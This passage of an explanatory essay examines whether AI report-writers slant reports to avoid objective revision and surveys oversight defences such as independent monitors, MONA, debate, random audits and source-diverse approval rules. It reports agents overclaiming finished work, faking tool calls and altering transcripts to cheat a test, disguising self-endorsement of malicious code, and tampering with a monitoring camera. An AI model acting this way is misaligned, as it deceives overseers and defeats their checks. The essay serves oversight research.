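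### Are the errors careless, or do they lean one way?

If a report writer carelessly exaggerates some complaints and plays down others, its errors may partly cancel out over a year. But if it consistently plays complaints down, every revision will be weaker than it should be.

A consistent slant in an AI system's reports could come from seeking readers' approval or from protecting its current objective. The two usually look the same, because most teams hope to hear that their system is working well.

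Smyth and colleagues' results fit several explanations. The researchers did not measure how often agents understated their work, because they put every run that touched all the files into one category, whatever the agent had reported. Even if overclaims far outnumbered understatements, that would not prove that the agents were seeking approval. An agent that habitually ends its reviews with "I read all the files" will overclaim whenever it stops early and will never understate its work.

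Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward convincing reports more than honest ones. Another possibility is that models usually finished their tasks during training, so they never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and neither requires the model to care about its objective.

In the follow-up tests, Chu counted 39 summaries with unsupported restrictions and 15 with unsupported permissions from the two models. Most of the confirmed errors therefore added restrictions, which is not what one would expect from agents trying to escape oversight. However, these errors concerned permissions, not the quality of the agents' work, and the program that selected summaries may have been better at finding one kind of error than the other.

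A false report can also be an honest mistake. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that all its software tests passed when one had failed. If the agent noted the failure in its reasoning just before writing the report, that is evidence of dishonesty. Without such evidence, it is unclear whether the agent was dishonest, since it may have lost the failed result in an earlier summary. The paper's definition of dishonesty excludes omissions, so it would not cover reports that merely fail to mention a gap.

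Some evidence suggests that models know more than they report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. The company rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. The models confessed to bad behaviour even when the main answer hid it. When a confession failed, the model was usually confused. The admissions show that ignorance does not explain every misleading answer, but they do not show how many result from a wish for approval.

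Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a clearer incident from 2026, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are records of actions the agent takes with software.

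In another case, which Willison quotes from AISI, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project during a security test. It then endorsed the code from a second account, and a summary of its reasoning shows that it delayed the endorsement to make it look independent. Both agents manipulated evidence to get a result accepted, but they were trying to complete a task, and neither case shows a system protecting its objective from revision.

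An experiment could separate these explanations by giving report writers the same logs, with known faults. It would vary whether the reader hopes to keep or change the objective, and which decision would raise the writer's later reward.

| Reader hopes to | Writer's reward rises if the team | Errors from carelessness or habit | Errors from seeking approval | Errors from seeking reward through the revision |
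|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the objective | Keeps it | Unaffected by the conditions | Favour keeping it | Favour keeping it |
| Change the objective | Keeps it | Unaffected by the conditions | Favour changing it | Favour keeping it |
| Keep the objective | Changes it | Unaffected by the conditions | Favour keeping it | Favour changing it |

The researchers would need to train writers under the different rewards. If they only described the rewards in a prompt, they would find out how a model responds to the description, but not what it learns when a revision affects its reward. Each writer would also need to go through enough revisions to learn how they affect its reward.

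No developer or evaluator appears to have published such an experiment. It might also be hard to make one convincing, because a model that recognizes the experiment could report more honestly than it would in normal use. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Developers could avoid this problem by comparing the reports used in a random sample of past revisions with the original logs, and counting how many errors favoured keeping the old objective. They would need about 200 errors to reliably distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one. If 4% of reports contained an error, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 reports, which would take almost two years at 50 a week. The results would show whether the errors leaned one way, but developers would still need the experiment to find out why.

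## Defences: separating overseers from the system and using different overseers

Developers can limit the harm from slanted reports without knowing what causes the slant. They can separate the people and models that judge a system from the system itself, so that it has fewer ways to affect their judgement. They can also use several overseers that differ enough not to miss the same faults. However, every form of separation leaves the system some way to influence its overseers, and AI models from different developers share more mistakes than one might expect.

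### Fresh conversations and different models

The easiest way to separate the monitor from the system is to have it judge an action in a new conversation. This removes self-attribution bias, but the monitor may still recognize its own style or share a goal with the system. It will also read any explanation the system attaches to its work.

Developers can hide that explanation. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with twelve small monitors that checked an AI agent's proposed payments. Notes planted in the agent's justification led many of the monitors to block correct payments. When Zanolini hid the justification, the error rate fell to within five percentage points of the rate without an attack. A reviewer at the video site could compare a drafted reward function with the team's decision before reading the assistant's note. The reviewer would then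 see that the draft penalized videos labelled harmful, although the team had asked for a penalty on regretted minutes.

If the monitor is a different model, it also isn't judging its own writing, and it probably lacks any goal that two copies of one model would share. The two models can still share a reward, because that depends on how the developer scores them.

A different model may also be lenient toward models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine open models judged other models' answers to exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.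 Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

A team with only one suitable model could try to disguise the text instead. In one set of tests, judges chose between their own wrong answer and another model's right one. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer it, and six of nine judges became more accurate overall. The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have picked the answer they agreed with. Editing can weaken a bias toward familiar wording, but it doesn't help when the monitor shares the writer's mistaken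 belief.

### Rewarding accuracy instead of the outcome

A monitor from another company still has a reason to be lenient if a revision would lower its own reward. Developers can remove this reason by scoring the monitor on whether its reports are accurate, whatever the team decides. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends that overseers have no stake in the main reward and that the team that tunes agents for performance not set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

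Even a small remaining stake can change a decision. Suppose a monitor reports a probability *q* that an objective is faulty and receives a reward of 1 − (*q* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if investigators later find a fault and 0 if they don't. If the monitor's own estimate is *p*, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting *p*. Now suppose that a higher reported probability makes a revision more likely, which reduces the monitor's expected reward by *g* × *q*. Its best report becomes *p* − *g*/2. If *p* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.4, the monitor reports 0.4, and a team that revises objectives when the reported probability is above 0.5 does not revise this one.

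Scoring a monitor for accuracy also requires someone to find out whether its reports are true and whether it failed to flag any faults. If readers score reports by how accurate they seem, the monitor is again rewarded for getting their approval.

An accurate reporter may also fail to convince anyone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the reward depended on its own verdict, but progress was slow when the reward depended on convincing a weaker AI judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or its feedback was too noisy.

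### Samples that the system did not choose

People who read only flags and summaries depend on a model to choose what they see. A random sample of raw complaints or logs removes that dependence if the system cannot affect how the sample is drawn. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends random audits as well as audits triggered by alarms, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

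A small sample is enough to find common problems. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a reader must read 29 items if the problem affects 10% of them, 149 if it affects 2%, and about 3,000 if it affects one in a thousand. The video site's team could therefore find widespread complaints about health scares in an afternoon, but it would probably miss harm to a few vulnerable viewers.

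Random sampling doesn't undo a system's influence on people. Viewers whose tastes the recommender has changed may not complain, so even a fair sample of complaints would leave them out.

### Training that removes the gain from influence

Separating overseers from a system limits how much it can influence their judgement. Developers can also change training so that the system gains less from influencing its overseers.

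Decoupled approval asks for feedback on an action that the system didn't take. Suppose a system writes reports for readers who would normally give an honest report 6 points and a cheerful one 4, but who add 5 points to anything they rate on a day when they receive a cheerful report. If they rate the report the system sends, an honest one gets 6 and a cheerful one gets 9, so training favours cheerfulness. Under decoupled approval, the system sends one report and the readers rate a separate draft, chosen independently. On days when they receive an honest report, an honest draft earns 6 and a cheerful draft 4. On days when they receive a cheerful report, the drafts earn 11 and 9. The honest draft scores 2 points more in both cases, so training favours honesty.

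*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* compares decoupled approval to having a person approve every action before it happens, which would also protect the feedback but take far too long. Decoupling lets people give feedback later, but they have to rate unsent drafts and judge the long-term effects of each one. The protection still depends on cheerful reports raising every rating equally, and a system may tamper by accident even when it gains nothing.

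Process-based feedback scores the steps of the work instead of the result. At the video site, raters could check whether the report writer opened every complaint and counted them correctly, and ignore what the team decided afterwards. The writer would gain nothing from a favourable decision, though it could still benefit from a step that only looks right to the rater.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Models trained on final answers got 16.6% of the answers wrong, and models trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 14.8% wrong. The difference in reasoning errors was larger. Among solutions with the right answer, at least 12.4% contained a mistaken step when reinforcement learning rewarded only the answer, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained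 by reinforcement learning on step-by-step feedback. The figures for mistaken steps are imprecise because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

Labelling individual reasoning steps takes a lot of human labour. Uesato and colleagues used nearly 10,000 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions, and the annotators had to understand each one. Training a reward model only on final answers took less labour and worked almost as well. The model learned to favour sound steps, and reinforcement learning on its scores reduced reasoning errors to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be particular to their dataset.

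### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive much later, so it can teach a system to prepare an easier evaluation for itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. At each step, training uses only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

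Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, using the same feedback for MONA and for ordinary training. In the setting closest to objective revision, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model received less measured reward but wrote better programs.

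In another setting, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summaries to decide whether to approve each loan. Under ordinary training, nationality still affected the decisions, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. Under MONA, it did not affect them. In the last setting, an agent on a small grid had to push a block into a hole while monitored by a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

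In a causal influence diagram of MONA, the agent can gain at each step by influencing its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. A report writer trained this way would have no reason to keep an easy objective in place for next month, but it could still gain by persuading this week's rater that a misleading report will be useful. The protection also depends on whether training assigns credit correctly. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, some agents trained on immediate reward alone still learned to pursue a delayed benefit.

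The overseer must predict consequences instead of measuring them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, nationality began to influence the loan decisions again. Raters for the video site should therefore not score a report by how many minutes people watched the following month. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and begins to test approval scores that fall between predicting consequences and measuring them.

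A system trained with MONA can miss good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for current systems, because they considered those systems' mistakes limited enough to handle with better monitoring. A report-writing system would probably lose less than a recommender system, since a report is useful only if people understand it.

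### How much a second monitor adds

None of these methods ensures that a monitor will notice a fault, so developers often add another one. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults and the team investigates whenever either raises a flag. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of faults. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

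At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of faults get past both monitors. The second monitor catches fewer than half of the faults the first missed, instead of nine in ten.

Separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. In a classic test published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had not copied one another, but some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made similar mistakes there.

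AI models show the same pattern. Goel and colleagues measure the similarity of two models by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two monitors that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance. If both miss the same 5.5% of cases, they agree on 91%, which is halfway between chance and full agreement and gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

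That study used models from 2024, but newer ones still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. In a wider comparison, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models.

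Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss from correlated errors by calculating how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a language test, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

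People often disagree about the sentences in Kohli's language tests, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0 votes, on a different task where judges chose the better of two responses.

### A weaker monitor can be worth adding

Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between frontier judges and small open models, averaging 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate, averaging 66% on the same task. The following figures use round error rates to show how lower correlation and lower accuracy can offset each other when the first monitor misses 10% of faults.

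| Second monitor | Faults it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| A weaker, less similar model | 35% | 0.07 | 4.5% |

The weaker monitor is just as useful here, though it would probably raise more false alarms. It is also less useful in a vote. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a majority vote of the three frontier judges was 93.3% accurate, while a panel of six frontier and five small judges was 91.5% accurate. But on a safety dataset, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the frontier panel 68.0%.

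A team therefore has to measure its monitors before deciding how to combine them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and the mistakes the judges share. At the video site, the cases could be past objectives whose faults the team has already confirmed.

### Counting sources instead of votes

The judges in those studies all read the same text, but each of Zanolini's monitors read one of three records of a payment: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's portal. Four small models each checked every source separately, making twelve monitors. Zanolini then tried to fool them into approving fraudulent payments or blocking correct ones.

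Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through one of the records, and it fooled only the monitors that read that record. Two monitors were much more likely to fail together if they shared a source, but running the same model made almost no difference. The stronger models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored nearly all the planted instructions, but a false record misled them too.

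Zanolini therefore proposes approving a payment only if the monitors that accept it have read at least two sources between them. On new data, with each rule tuned to let almost no fraud through, the rules blocked these shares of correct payments:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Vote weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
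| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The rule failed a stricter test that Zanolini had specified in advance. One attack led so many monitors to reject correct payments that those still approving them all read the same source. No rule for combining the twelve verdicts could then both protect against a false record and guarantee that correct payments were approved. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment with the vendor record solved this problem for the attacks tested. The program can still be wrong if the record is wrong, but arguments can't change its result.

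By this reasoning, three models that all read the Monday report count as one source. The video site would do better with one monitor reading the viewing logs, another the complaints and a third the regret survey, along with a simple program that calculates regretted minutes. It could keep the current objective only if monitors using at least two different sources approved it. One monitor's failure to report a problem would then not be enough to keep a faulty objective in place.

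However, payments are easier to check than well-being. Each of Zanolini's records was enough on its own to verify a payment, while viewing logs cannot show whether people regret what they watched. The false records and notes also came from a researcher, not from a system trained to protect its objective.

### Monitors with opposite interests

Debate training gives overseers different interests instead of different evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, a solver answered a mathematics problem and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver was right. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the solver's reward. In the comparison run, the solver faced the same judge without a critic.

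Without a critic, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge approved, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

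The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did. A monitor rewarded for finding fault would probably criticize good objectives as well as bad ones.

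Training also took longer, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver to solve problems. Because one model played both roles, the critic may not know enough to spot some of the solver's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Wells and others in which debate improved accuracy but reward hacking got worse. They think that study's tasks were too easy for its model. Neither study tested debate on questions without an answer key, such as whether viewers are better off.

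### Rules borrowed from human institutions

Competition authorities and regulators have long tried to prevent collusion among people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, published in January 2026, considers how their methods might apply to AI.

Leniency rules let the truck maker MAN avoid a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. Developers could similarly let the first monitor to report a colluding partner keep its reward, and take away the partner's. They could also train separate whistleblower agents that earn rewards only for reporting collusion. Both methods require someone to verify the reports, since an agent might make false accusations to collect the reward. This may be harder than verifying a human whistleblower's report, which can be backed by emails, because an AI system's suspicion may rest on internal calculations that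 nobody can check.

Punishment is also harder to apply to AI systems. A developer can copy a model, alter it slightly and release it under a new name, so the threat of losing future rewards may be a weak deterrent. Investigators may also struggle to tell collusion from similar behaviour caused by shared training data.

Regulators often rotate staff to keep them from adopting the views of the industry they oversee. Developers can rotate monitors too, but a new version of the same model may make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, and their errors still correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. Rotation is more likely to help if the replacement has different training or reads different evidence.

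### People as independent overseers

People may provide a more independent check on an AI model than another model would, because they differ from it in more ways, but they are slow and expensive and tend to trust a capable system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After being able to research each answer online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half also received research questions written by the same model, but these gave them no overall advantage.

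In a preliminary experiment, an older model alone answered 75% of questions correctly, while people who consulted it answered 69% correctly. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. They suggest that people in that study succeeded partly by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else. This strategy can raise scores, but it provides no check on the model's answers to the questions people cannot judge themselves.

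Adding more people won't remove a bias they all share, particularly if they have all read the same report. Members of the video site's team could form their own views by reading the random sample of complaints before they open the Monday report. Recchia and colleagues did not test whether this order helps.
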